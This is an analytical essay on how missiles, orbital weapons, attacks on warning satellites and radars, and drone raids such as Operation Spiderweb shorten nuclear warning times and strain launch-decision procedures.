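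Satellites and radar also cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia and China build hypersonic weapons that can carry either. The American designs are conventional, but an officer in Moscow would have to take that on trust. The same problem arose earlier with ballistic missiles. In the 2000s the United States considered putting conventional warheads on some of its Trident submarine missiles, but gave up the idea partly because another state might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

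A state can settle both questions by waiting for the impact. It loses little by waiting if it can still retaliate afterwards, at least when the attack is small. The uncertainty is most dangerous when a leader believes the missile may destroy the state's ability to retaliate.

### Distance matters more than speed

The flight times above suggest that launching from closer, rather than switching to a glider, is what drastically shortens a warning. At 8,500 km, replacing a ballistic missile on its ordinary path with a glider cuts the flight time by three minutes, while moving the glider's launch site 2,500 km closer cuts it by nine.

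For short ranges there is a convenient rule. Ignoring the Earth's curvature and the time the motors burn, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path takes

t = √(2R/g)

to cover a distance R. For 1,800 km that comes to about ten minutes, and for 1,200 km about eight. These are ordinary ballistic missiles, of a kind that both superpowers had decades ago.

NATO's Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders most. The United States began deploying these nuclear missiles in West Germany in November 1983, two months after Petrov's alarm. Their official range of 1,800 km was too short to reach Moscow, about 2,000 km away, but Soviet officials did not believe the figure and said Moscow would have well under ten minutes. At the official range, the rule gives about ten minutes for targets in the western Soviet Union, and a lower path would take less. The fear of losing the leadership so quickly was one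 reason the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for getting a launch order through even if the leaders were dead. A 1987 treaty eliminated the Pershing II and its Soviet counterparts, but it ended in 2019, and missiles of this range have been coming back since.

#### Oreshnik

News reports regularly call Russia's Oreshnik hypersonic, but it does not glide and is hypersonic only in the sense that any long-range ballistic missile is. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) describes it as probably the first two stages of a Yars ICBM, with a range of around 3,500 km and a payload of up to six nuclear warheads or containers of inert metal darts. Euronews (2026), reporting on its use in an attack on Kyiv in May 2026, notes that its path is predictable, so a defender can work out the target much as with an ICBM. The one Russia fired at a factory in Dnipro in November 2024 carried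 only darts, but no sensor could have established that in flight.

Russian estimates of Oreshnik's flight time vary widely. Dixon's *What Vladimir Putin’s nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile means for NATO security* cites a graphic from the state broadcaster RT that gave 12 minutes to Warsaw, 15 to Berlin and 20 to London and Paris. NTD's *Nuclear-Capable Oreshnik Missiles Have Entered Active Service, Moscow Says* cites the news agency TASS, which gave 17 minutes from the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia to NATO's headquarters in Brussels. These times are believable. Kyiv Post's *Russia Rattles Sabers With Claims of Big Missile Stationed in Belarus* gives much shorter times from a launcher in Belarus, three minutes to Berlin and six to Brussels. The likely base is about 1,200 km from Berlin, so a three-minute flight would require an average speed of 6.8 km/s. That is faster than the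 ICBM from Vypolzovo at the end of its burn and more than twice the 3 km/s that Euronews reports for Oreshnik. Eight minutes to Berlin is a more reasonable estimate.

A short distance does not guarantee a short flight. The missile that hit Dnipro from Kapustin Yar, about 800 km away, reportedly flew for 15 minutes, while a direct arc would have taken around seven. CSIS infers from the flight time that Russia sent it on a high, lofted path.

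Russia says that Oreshnik has been in active service in Belarus since December 2025. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, spoke of up to ten systems (PBS, *Russia's nuclear-capable Oreshnik missiles now in active service, Moscow says*). Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify the probable site as Krichev-6, a disused airfield where builders had installed a new railhead of the kind Russia's strategic missile forces use. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of an Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus (Murdoch 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026), which collects the competing claims, lists no separate confirmation of the statement.

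Krichev-6 is only five kilometres from the Russian border, so a launcher on the Russian side would have practically the same flight times. *Russia Claims Oreshnik Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missile Now “On Combat Duty” In Belarus* (Newdick, 2025) calls the strategic value of the deployment questionable, which is right as far as warning is concerned. The presence of a missile of this range in Russia's western regions matters for warning, whether or not it is also deployed in Belarus.

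Oreshnik cannot reach Washington or the American silos, but it can reach London and Paris, whose governments have little reason to launch on warning. For them, the lost minutes matter more for getting leaders to safety and alerting air defences. Commanders there may also accept weaker evidence of an attack. The Nautilus Institute, a research group that analysed a partly declassified Strategic Command instruction, finds that American warning for regional forces tolerates possible false warnings to gain more time to alert people. Tolerating them is sensible when the response is to take shelter, but much less so if the same report might prompt a strike.

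#### Dark Eagle

The American counterpart is Dark Eagle, a ground-launched glider with a conventional warhead and a range of more than 1,700 miles (about 2,700 km). It could reach Moscow from Germany, where the United States announced in July 2024 that it would station long-range weapons. Judson (2024) reported in *US to send Tomahawks, hypersonics, other long-range fires to Germany* that the plan included hypersonic missiles.

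The Trump administration has effectively shelved that plan, according to Höller (2026), in *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*. Slayton (2026), in *Army long-range missile unit created to deploy to Europe*, writes that the Pentagon cancelled the missile battalion's move in May 2026. One reason, according to ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026), is worry in the Pentagon that the missiles would provoke Russia. The weapon itself is ready. An American general described the first battery as "fully fielded" in Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*, published in November 2026, three years after the original target date.

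If a later government revived the plan, Russian officers would face a problem like the one in 1983, made worse by a weapon that can turn in flight. The weapon's lack of a nuclear warhead would only partly reassure them, since conventional weapons can also destroy command posts and radars. The journal article *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* argues that the American fear of falling behind in hypersonic weapons is misplaced and that their spread is a greater concern. It also warns that a state with too little time to decide may let officers retaliate without approval from above. On the flight times given here, that warning applies mostly to states with hostile missiles nearby, whether or not those missiles are hypersonic.

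### India and Pakistan

The missile that has caused the most worry between India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed neighbours, is BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, or about 1 km/s, which is too slow to count as hypersonic.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said its air defence centre picked up a fast object over India at 6.43 p.m. The object first flew on a course inside India, then suddenly turned towards Pakistan and came down at 6.50 near the town of Mian Channu, 124 km from the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Two days later India acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

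Pakistani officers thus had about seven minutes from first detection to impact, and less from when the missile turned. It flew at less than a fifth of an ICBM's speed, but its ability to manoeuvre still concealed its destination. The officers did not fire back. The two countries were not fighting and there was only one missile, so the officers had much the same reasons for doubt as Petrov, although Pakistan has not published their reasoning.

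On 10 May 2025, after several days of fighting, India struck the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of Pakistan's army. In July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in a television interview that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead.

Sanaullah's figure of 30 to 45 seconds is plausible, though he is a politician who was speaking two months after the event, and no radar log is public. A BrahMos covers 30 to 45 km in that time, much less than the distance from Nur Khan to Indian-held territory, so he cannot have meant the whole flight. He may have meant the time after a radar first detected the missile. A missile flying 100 m above flat ground crosses the horizon of a ground-level radar about 36 km away, and at 1 km/s it covers that distance in 36 seconds. Hills would shorten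 the warning, but it would be longer with a radar on a mast or an aircraft.

Hardly any of the checks that caught the earlier false alarms can be done in 36 seconds. In June 1980 NORAD took three and a half minutes just to give a formal answer. In 36 seconds an officer can look at how many missiles there are and consider whether the two countries are at war. In May 2025 the fighting would have made a harmless explanation seem less likely. Pakistan's commanders could still wait for the impact, and they did. Within seconds they knew that the warhead was conventional.

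## Could weapons in orbit cut the warning to a few minutes?

The shortest warnings come from missiles launched close to their targets, which requires a nearby base, submarine or border. A satellite in low orbit needs none of these, because it circles the Earth a few hundred kilometres up in about an hour and a half and may cross a distant country several times a day. A nuclear weapon on such a path could leave orbit and land within minutes. But a large rocket has to put it in orbit first, and early-warning satellites detect that rocket about a minute after launch. The remaining warning time therefore depends mostly on whether officers recognise the launch as an attack.

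### Soviet, Russian and Chinese orbital weapons

In the early 1960s both superpowers considered keeping nuclear weapons in orbit permanently. Wright and Fetter explain that both countries soon preferred missiles on land and in submarines, which were easier to guard and maintain. Soviet designers kept a related idea, the *fractional orbital bombardment system* (FOBS), in which a rocket puts the weapon into orbit and a small motor pushes it back down onto its target before it completes one orbit. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hinted at it in March 1962 when, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he boasted that "global missiles cannot be spotted in time to prepare any measures against them".

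Orbital weapons appealed to the Soviet Union because they could reach the United States from the south. American radars faced north, since Soviet ballistic missiles would come over the Arctic. The route over the South Pole is about 30,000 km, too far for a ballistic missile, but a weapon in orbit can fly any distance. The Soviet Union tested its system from 1966 to 1971 and declared it operational in 1968. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* counts 18 silos and dates the first operational unit to August 1969. The weapon typically missed by several kilometres, according to *Strategic Implications of Hypersonic Attacks from Space* (Hays, 2025), so it posed little danger to buried missile silos.

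The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. According to The Space Review, Moscow argued that a weapon that never completed an orbit did not count, and the Johnson administration said publicly that the system did not violate the treaty. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, suggests that Washington wanted to protect the new treaty and could safely overlook such an inaccurate weapon. Washington did close the gap in its radar coverage with a large south-facing radar in Florida, which began operating in 1969 and is still in use.

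The Soviet Union started dismantling the system in 1982. A 1972 treaty had already limited the missile defences the system was meant to evade, and the SALT II agreement of 1979, which neither side ratified, had banned it by name.

President Vladimir Putin revived the idea in 2018, when he said that a new heavy ICBM, Sarmat, could attack over either pole. An animation showed it on what looked like a fractional orbit. Stein records a successful Sarmat launch on 12 May 2026, after a troubled development. A successful launch does not show that Russia can bring a warhead down from orbit. The only tests of that ability by Moscow that Wright and Fetter mention are Soviet ones from 1966 to 1971.

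China's test in August 2021 caused more alarm. According to press reports, a spacecraft flew round the Earth and then released a hypersonic glider, which dived at a ground target. Hays writes that the test surprised Western intelligence and prompted talk of a near-"Sputnik moment". Wright and Fetter find it less surprising, because China had been flying a reusable space plane since September 2020 and the same technology can be used for a glider. They also note doubts about whether the vehicle was a true glider.

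For a fast surprise attack from orbit, a glider would be a worse choice than an ordinary warhead. It loses more than 1 km/s of speed pulling out of its fall before it can glide, and gliding to its full range takes over 20 minutes.

### An attack that officers recognise at launch

Wright and Fetter compared three ways of sending a warhead 7,500 km from Russia to Washington. Each payload is shown as a share of what the same missile could carry on the ordinary path.

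| Path | Greatest height | Flight time | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ballistic | 1,370 km | About 30 min | 100% |
| Depressed trajectory | About 300 km | About 21 min | 80% |
| Fractional orbit | 120 km | About 18.5 min | 45%, including the motor that brings it down |

Going into orbit saves only two and a half minutes over a depressed trajectory, and a better design could not save much more. At the orbital speed of 7.8 km/s, a weapon takes 16 minutes to travel 7,500 km, not counting the time to speed up or come down.

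If officers know from earlier tests or from spies that the rocket belongs to a FOBS, they can alert the president as quickly as for any ICBM. But the president then has less time to respond. Wright and Fetter assume that the whole flight takes about 20 minutes, which leaves roughly 10 minutes between the alert and the first explosion, compared with roughly 20 for an ICBM. In that time the president has to deliberate, send an order and perhaps move to a safer place.

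Officers would also have poorer evidence of the attack. Radar can detect a weapon at an altitude of 120 km only within about 1,000 km, a distance the weapon covers in a little over two minutes. Radars well forward of the target would detect it sooner, and Wright and Fetter estimate that radar would confirm the attack at about minute 15, compared with minute 10 for an ordinary ICBM. Even then, officers could not predict the target accurately until the motor that brings the weapon down had stopped, at about minute 18. For most of the flight, they might be confident that an attack was coming without knowing whether it was aimed at the government or at a remote base.

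Wright and Fetter conclude that the United States would still have time to launch a response, so an attacker could not count on escaping one. That conclusion looks optimistic for the silo missiles, because the two-sensor rule bars a launch before radar confirmation and Blair allows about five minutes for sending and checking the order. If the president gave the order at minute 15, without any deliberation, it would reach the silos at minute 20, as the first warheads landed. The conclusion is better supported for submarines, which can fire later as long as someone has sent the order.

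Today such a weapon would probably serve mainly to get past missile defences. At 120 km it would, like a glider, fly too low for the American interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025), an American think tank, links China's interest in such weapons to future defences based in space.

But Wright and Fetter find that over a distance of 10,000 km, a missile could deliver only a third to a half as much warhead mass through orbit as on the ordinary path. Suppose it can carry three warheads on the ordinary path or one into orbit, and the orbital warhead always gets through. The orbital path then delivers more warheads on average only if the defence stops more than two-thirds of the ordinary ones. Wright and Fetter think decoys and similar tricks could prevent that.

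An orbital weapon kept for retaliation might even make a crisis calmer. A state has less reason to fire early if it trusts that, even after an attack on it, its missiles could get through the enemy's defences.

### An attack that passes for a satellite launch

The warning falls to a few minutes only if officers mistake the weapon for a satellite. They see many real satellite launches. The United States, China and Russia together carried out 303 space launches in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. Analysts normally recognise a space launch from its plume within minutes, and the launching state has usually warned air traffic in advance. If both the plume and the air traffic warning matched those of a satellite launch, the first sign of an attack would be the weapon's motor firing to take it out of orbit.

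Wright and Fetter worked through hypothetical attacks of this kind from Russia and from China. The warning would be about seven to nine minutes if the weapon comes down on its first orbit, and about three to five if it stays in orbit for hours first. But the longer wait gives the target country more time to become suspicious.

| Attack | First recognised sign | Time from that sign to impact |
|---|---|---|
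| Ordinary ICBM | Launch | About 29 min |
| FOBS, recognised | Launch | About 19 min |
| FOBS, disguised, first orbit | Motor fires to leave orbit | 7–9 min |
| FOBS, disguised, hours in orbit | Motor fires to leave orbit | 3–5 min |

The last two rows are upper limits. Satellites often fire their motors to change orbit, so officers might need to track the object for a while before they realised it was coming down.

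In Blair's timeline, the warning teams need three minutes after the first detection to report how confident they are, and officers reach the president within the next five. With nine minutes of warning, the president might have only just joined the call when the warheads landed. With three, the teams would still be preparing their report. Wright and Fetter expect that with warning times in this range, leaders could not move to safety and might never hear that an attack was under way. This makes a *decapitation strike* conceivable, which is an attack meant to kill the people who could order retaliation or destroy their command posts. It would need few warheads because it would leave most of the American arsenal alone.

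Hays claims more broadly that hypersonic gliders and depressed trajectories can cut the warning to under ten minutes. He cites earlier work by Wright and Tracy, but Wright's figure for a depressed flight from Russia to Washington is 21 minutes. Over intercontinental distances, only the disguise cuts the warning to under ten minutes.

### What would hold an attacker back

A state could not easily be sure that its warheads would survive the fall from orbit. Wright and Fetter calculate that a warhead coming down from orbit absorbs at least 60 per cent more heat than one on an ordinary ballistic path, and about twice as much if it has to steer well to one side. The heat also has longer to soak inwards, from twice as long in the steepest descents to almost nine times as long in the shallowest. A cautious government would want to test re-entry from orbit, and other countries would probably notice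 the test. If they have detected no such test, they have some reason to think that the capability is unreliable. Wright and Fetter do not treat the absence of a detected test as a guarantee, because a government that saw no alternative might rely on its computer models and accept the risk.

The launch notices are another obstacle. States usually publish them two or three days ahead, so an attacker who decided on a disguised strike and launched it the same day would attract attention. This protection is weaker in a long crisis, when a notice might already be in force. Real launches are postponed so often that a changed date would not seem strange.

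Keeping weapons in orbit permanently would avoid the launch problem but create others. It would openly break the Outer Space Treaty, although nobody has yet found a way to tell from outside whether a satellite carries a warhead. The weapons would need maintenance, partly because their tritium, a form of hydrogen, decays by half every 12 years. Maintaining them in orbit would be difficult. At any moment, most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. The Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026) adds that radiation and debris would make them unreliable and that an enemy could shoot them down. It concludes that they would have no net advantage over weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

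The most important doubt about a decapitation strike is whether it would prevent retaliation even if it succeeded. The submarines, most of the silos and many of the bombers would survive, and the attacker could not know whether a successor with the authority to order their use had survived too. The United States reportedly keeps a successor away from Washington during the president's annual State of the Union address, and it could do the same in a crisis. Wright and Fetter therefore think a government would try such a strike only if it already expected an American nuclear attack and hoped to weaken or delay it. Those circumstances are narrow, but both sides would be watching their warning screens most anxiously then.

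### Why the reaction may be more dangerous than the weapon

Wright and Fetter do not consider FOBS a "game-changing advance". It is essentially a missile on a very low trajectory, and space programmes have used the necessary technology for decades. The short warning is not new either. A 1976 US Air Force study estimated that a Soviet weapon leaving orbit would give about three minutes' warning, the same as in Wright and Fetter's most extreme case. For years after that estimate, the US president kept control of the launch decision. The difference now is the number of satellite launches among which a weapon might be hidden.

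They do see a danger that states might respond by shortening their own procedures in a crisis. Three minutes is too short for a human decision, however well the president has rehearsed it. A government determined to retaliate before impact would have to make part of the decision in advance. It could let officers launch without the president, order them to treat an unexplained manoeuvre in orbit as an attack, or drop the requirement for radar confirmation. Any of these changes would also apply to false alarms, and most satellite manoeuvres have nothing to do with a nuclear attack.

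Suppose a Chinese weather satellite unexpectedly fires its motor over the Pacific during a severe crisis. Under today's procedures, analysts would track it for a few minutes and find that it was staying in orbit, but under rules written for a three-minute warning, the launch order might already have gone out by then. Manoeuvres like this are common and an attack disguised as one is improbable, so a procedure built around such an attack would probably do more harm than good.

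### Losing the warning satellites

An enemy can also shorten the warning without a faster weapon, by attacking the satellites that detect launches. Without them, the first sign of an ordinary ICBM would be radar contact at about minute 10 instead of the plume at minute 1. Those nine lost minutes exceed the roughly seven that the president has to deliberate in Blair's timeline. Against a FOBS on a low orbit, radar alone would give about five minutes of warning.

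Losing the satellites would also remove one of the two independent checks, and two of the earlier false alarms show that neither satellites nor radar is reliable enough alone. In 1983 the lack of any radar contact helped Petrov to reject the satellites' false report. In October 1979 the false report came from a radar.

A government that had lost its satellites would have to choose between two bad rules. It could still require warning from two kinds of sensor, but then it could not launch on warning, and its silo missiles might be destroyed on the ground. Or it could rely on radar alone, even though a radar once registered an old rocket body as a missile. The first rule is much safer for a country with submarines at sea, but a frightened government might not choose it.

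Officers who lost contact with an early-warning satellite would also have some reason to expect a nuclear attack, just when they had lost the best means of checking for one. According to Stein, Soviet and later Russian planners have treated the destruction of American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war, and in Soviet times the early-warning satellites were among the targets. A Soviet-built satellite interceptor was in service from 1978 to 1993.

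They could easily be wrong. Satellites also fail by themselves, and in a conventional war an enemy might attack them to stop them from detecting short-range missiles, as the same sensors did with Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Stein adds that no treaty now limits interference with the satellites that monitor nuclear forces, because the New START agreement between the United States and Russia has ended.

China would be the most exposed of the three. Gorgoń counted only a handful of Chinese warning satellites, so a single failure in a crisis could leave Beijing facing this choice.

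### A nuclear weapon against satellites

The United States says that Russia is developing a satellite that carries a nuclear weapon. The weapon would explode in space and damage other satellites, rather than come down on a target as a FOBS would. Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, made this distinction in a May 2024 statement that the Outer Space Institute reproduces. She said that Russia had not deployed the weapon and that it could make low orbit unusable for a time. Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told The Times in April 2026 that it would threaten "everyone's satellites in low Earth orbit", according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026). *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) describes a new Defense Intelligence Agency report that repeats the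 charge.

On 23 November 2026 three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch the satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). German officials would not confirm this, and the Russian embassy called it "unfounded". Pavel Podvig, who also doubted the more dramatic accounts of the 1995 alarm, told Cole that he saw no evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear into orbit (Cole, 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*).

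American officials have repeated their assessment for more than two years, which gives it some weight, but outsiders have little else to judge it by. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026), the German reporters believe that Sputnik-S is an operational version of Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022. Russia said that Cosmos 2553 was testing equipment under radiation. Bart Hendrickx, who tracks Russian satellites, thought it was probably a radar reconnaissance satellite and found no public sign of a direct link to a nuclear weapon. By April 2025 it was apparently tumbling out of control. If Russia did launch a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon, it would plainly violate the Outer Space Treaty, because the "fractional" argument does not apply to a satellite that stays in orbit.

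A nuclear explosion in low orbit would probably not blind the current American warning system. In a 1962 test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km up and disabled several satellites. RAND's *The Effects of High Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non Military Satellites* (2025) finds that an explosion at that height today would endanger many satellites in low orbit, but would not significantly affect those in geosynchronous orbit, 35,786 km up. The main American warning satellites are in geosynchronous orbit.

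A specialist interviewed by Aerospace America disagrees with RAND, saying the X-rays would damage any satellite in sight of the explosion, whatever its orbit. The distances involved support RAND's view, because X-rays weaken with the square of the distance. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit would receive less than a thousandth of the dose received by a satellite 1,000 km from the explosion. To damage satellites in geosynchronous orbit, an attacker would need a weapon that can reach that height. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports an intelligence assessment that China probably intends to field such weapons.

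The danger from a nuclear explosion in low orbit is growing, though, because the United States is moving part of its missile tracking there. It is deploying hundreds of small satellites, which SpaceNews says creates new vulnerabilities for nuclear command. An enemy would struggle to shoot down that many one at a time, but a nuclear explosion could damage them together. The Georgetown Security Studies Review lists the planned tracking satellites among those at immediate risk.

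These satellites are also the best placed to follow a glider or a low-flying orbital weapon that radar detects late. Fetter and colleagues suggested using a second infrared detection in place of radar. If the United States relied on these satellites for that detection, one explosion in low orbit could remove the check. Officers would then have only the high satellites and a radar that might not detect the weapon until its last few minutes of flight.

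## How do drones take away warning?

Drones can arrive with less warning than missiles, even though they are much slower. A propeller-driven attack drone cruises at about 180 km/h, less than a hundredth of the speed of an ICBM. But warning time starts only when someone recognises a possible attack, and the sensors used to detect missiles are poor at detecting drones. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of large rockets, and a drone's small engine gives off almost no heat by comparison. The big warning radars search for objects hundreds of kilometres up, far above where drones fly.

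Even radars meant for aircraft have trouble detecting drones. By the horizon rule used above for gliders, a radar at ground level can detect an object flying at 50 m from about 25 km away at most, which leaves about eight minutes at 180 km/h. A small drone also looks much like a bird on radar, and radar software often filters birds out. Other low-flying aircraft and missiles have also been hard to detect. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that American forces in Kuwait struggled two decades ago to intercept low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles because the forces lacked sensors that could detect the missiles at a distance. In 2015 a postal worker flew a gyrocopter undetected to the lawn of the US Capitol.

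An attacker can also cut out most of the flight by launching close to the target. At 100 km/h, a small drone released from a truck 5 km away arrives in three minutes, the same time American warning teams need just to assess a missile report. If nobody notices the drone on its way, there is no warning before the first explosion.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from inside Russia. The planning took more than 18 months, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Agents smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on ordinary cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who reportedly did not know what they were carrying, parked at fuel stations and lay-bys near the bases. The SBU opened the cabin roofs by remote control. Pilots outside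 Russia steered the drones using the Russian mobile phone network, and the air defences had no time to react.

Ukrainian officials said the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put the damage at 34 per cent of Russia's cruise missile carriers. In the first days, satellite images and videos confirmed fewer losses, which CSIS listed base by base.

| Base | Distance from Ukraine | Aircraft visibly destroyed or damaged |
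|---|---|---|
| Belaya, Siberia | Over 4,000 km | 4 Tu-95 and 3 Tu-22M3 bombers |
| Olenya, Arctic | About 1,900 km | 4 Tu-95 bombers, 1 transport aircraft |
| Ivanovo | About 700 km | 2 A-50 radar aircraft |
| Dyagilevo | About 470 km | Uncertain number of Tu-22M3 bombers |

That comes to at least 11 bombers and three other aircraft. A senior NATO official later estimated that the drones had destroyed 10 to 13 aircraft, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. The total of 41 is Ukraine's own count, but it may still be right, since satellite images can miss lighter damage.

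The loss to Russia's nuclear forces was smaller than the images suggested. CSIS counts about 65 bombers in the strategic nuclear force, including 52 Tu-95s but excluding the Tu-22M3, so the eight Tu-95s in the images are about an eighth of that force. Bombers carry 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads. If the 586 are spread evenly over the aircraft, the eight Tu-95s account for about 72 warheads, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Russia cannot easily replace the aircraft, though, because the Tu-95 is long out of production.

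The damage to the two A-50s affects warning more directly. A radar on a high-flying aircraft can detect low-flying objects much farther away than a ground radar can. Russia had only seven A-50s, so the raid probably left it less able to detect the next raid.

Russia's response was muted. The defence ministry claimed to have repelled attacks in three regions but admitted that several aircraft had caught fire. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would respond, and the foreign ministry alleged that the West had helped. CSIS, writing within days of the raid, found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. It suggested that Russia reacts mildly when Ukraine uses its own drones and more sharply when it believes the West was involved. That pattern is hard to test, because Russian officials allege Western involvement in both kinds of attack.

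### The strikes on Armavir and Orsk

A year earlier, on 22 or 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit part of the warning system itself, the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. The station has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of about 6,000 km, which cover the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, according to RFE/RL. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reported that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of them. Photographs taken from the ground appeared to show severe damage to both buildings. *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (The War Zone, 2024) explains that radar arrays are fragile, so even limited damage can put one out of action for a long time.

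On 26 May a drone reached the radar near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. The radar covers the Middle East and western China. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. The drone had flown more than 1,100 miles (about 1,800 km), according to a Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2024). At 180 km/h that would take about ten hours, roughly twenty times as long as an ICBM needs to fly from Russia to the United States. During the flight, Russian forces either did not recognise the drone as a threat to the radar or failed to stop it.

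A Ukrainian official told the Post that Russia was using the radars to track Ukrainian drones and missiles. The claim is partly credible for the Armavir radar. Ukraine had begun firing American ATACMS ballistic missiles at targets in Crimea a month earlier, and the radar could probably detect some of those launches. But Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, judged that the military benefit was modest, because the radar covers only a small slice of the war zone. The Orsk radar is too far away to help Russia in the war.

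The United States told Ukraine that it was concerned. An American official told the Post that Russia might believe it had become less able to detect a nuclear attack, even though the United States did not intend to launch one. Acton thinks everyone should want Russia to have a reliable warning system and to trust it. If Russian leaders think an American first strike could succeed, they are more likely to launch in response to a false or misread warning.

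Losing a radar makes a false warning harder to recognise, because operators can no longer use that radar to check whether missiles are coming. In 1983, Petrov had evidence that no missiles were coming because working radars detected none. The War Zone raised the same concern about Armavir, where Russia may have lost overlapping coverage that helped it rule out false alarms.

Acton notes that the Russian system has some redundancy, so the two strikes are unlikely to have weakened it much. He worried more about how Moscow would interpret them. Russian officials could not know that Ukraine would stop at two radars, and some probably suspected that the United States had ordered the attacks to prepare for a nuclear war. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, threatened an "asymmetrical response". American leaders might not have been calmer in Russia's place, since the first Trump administration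 had explicitly threatened that it might use nuclear weapons if someone attacked the American warning radars.

### The drone clause in Russia's nuclear doctrine

Six months after the radar strikes, Russia added drones to the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Putin approved the new doctrine on 19 November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), now lists as one condition "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that then cross Russia's border. The clause covers strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic vehicles.

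The same revision lowered the general threshold for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The 2020 version required a threat to the state's existence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, while the new one requires a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

Russian experts disagree about how far the drone clause goes. In a discussion by Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues, Dmitri Trenin reads it as making any massive air attack sufficient grounds for a nuclear strike, regardless of the drones' or missiles' capabilities. But the doctrine only lists conditions that make nuclear use possible and leaves the decision to the president. Oleg Krivolapov notes that Russia's leaders will decide what counts as "massive" according to the circumstances. The vagueness is deliberate, since keeping an adversary uncertain is one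 of the doctrine's stated principles.

Read literally, the clause would not have covered Operation Spiderweb, because those drones took off inside Russia and never flew across the border. That raid and the radar strikes better fit a separate condition, which covers attacks on important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack, so meeting a condition on paper does not necessarily lead to nuclear use.

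Suppose Russian officers receive a report that several hundred drones are crossing the border. Unlike an ICBM, a drone has no bright plume to reveal its type and launch site. The officers would first have to work out how many of the objects are real weapons rather than decoys or birds, and whether the total is "massive". Then they would have to judge what the objects carry. Small drones cannot carry a nuclear warhead, but some cruise missiles can, and a mixed raid might include both.

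They would also need to know the target. A raid on oil refineries is part of the present war, but a raid on several warning radars at once might be preparation for a missile attack. Identifying who was responsible would be harder still. Under the doctrine, an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support counts as a joint attack by both, so the officers would have to establish who had supplied the drones or chosen the targets, which radars and satellites cannot detect.

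Those judgements could take days, but a drone raid detected at the border leaves some time. Dyagilevo is about 470 km from Ukraine, a flight of more than two and a half hours at 180 km/h. Small drones also cannot destroy missiles in their silos, so leaders would lose little by waiting to see where the drones go. Leaders would be under much more pressure if the raid included fast missiles, which the same clause covers, or if the warning radars had already stopped working.

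### Drones over American bomber bases

In March 2026 unidentified drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to B-52 bombers and the headquarters of the command that runs America's bombers and ICBMs. The base confirmed "multiple unauthorized drones" in the week of 9 March and ordered people to take shelter on the first day. According to a confidential briefing document reported in *'Multiple waves' of unauthorized drones recently spotted* (Margolin and Katersky, 2026), waves of 12 to 15 drones flew over the base for around four hours a day. They appeared to be custom-built and resisted jamming, and the operators may have been testing how the base would respond.

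Senator Bill Cassidy, whom officials briefed on 27 March, gave a much lower count of five unauthorised flights, one by a hobbyist and four of unclear origin. The accounts might agree if he counted each day's drones as one episode, because the document mentions no drones on two of the seven days, but this is a guess. In late March DroneLife (2026) found no public evidence of a foreign operator, and DroneXL wrote in August that the authorities had announced no arrests.

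The drones did no reported damage, but they forced the base to close its flight line. If drones were over the runway during a real missile warning, when bombers have only minutes to escape, commanders would have to risk collisions or lose the aircraft. They would probably take the risk, but even a short delay could keep some bombers from escaping.

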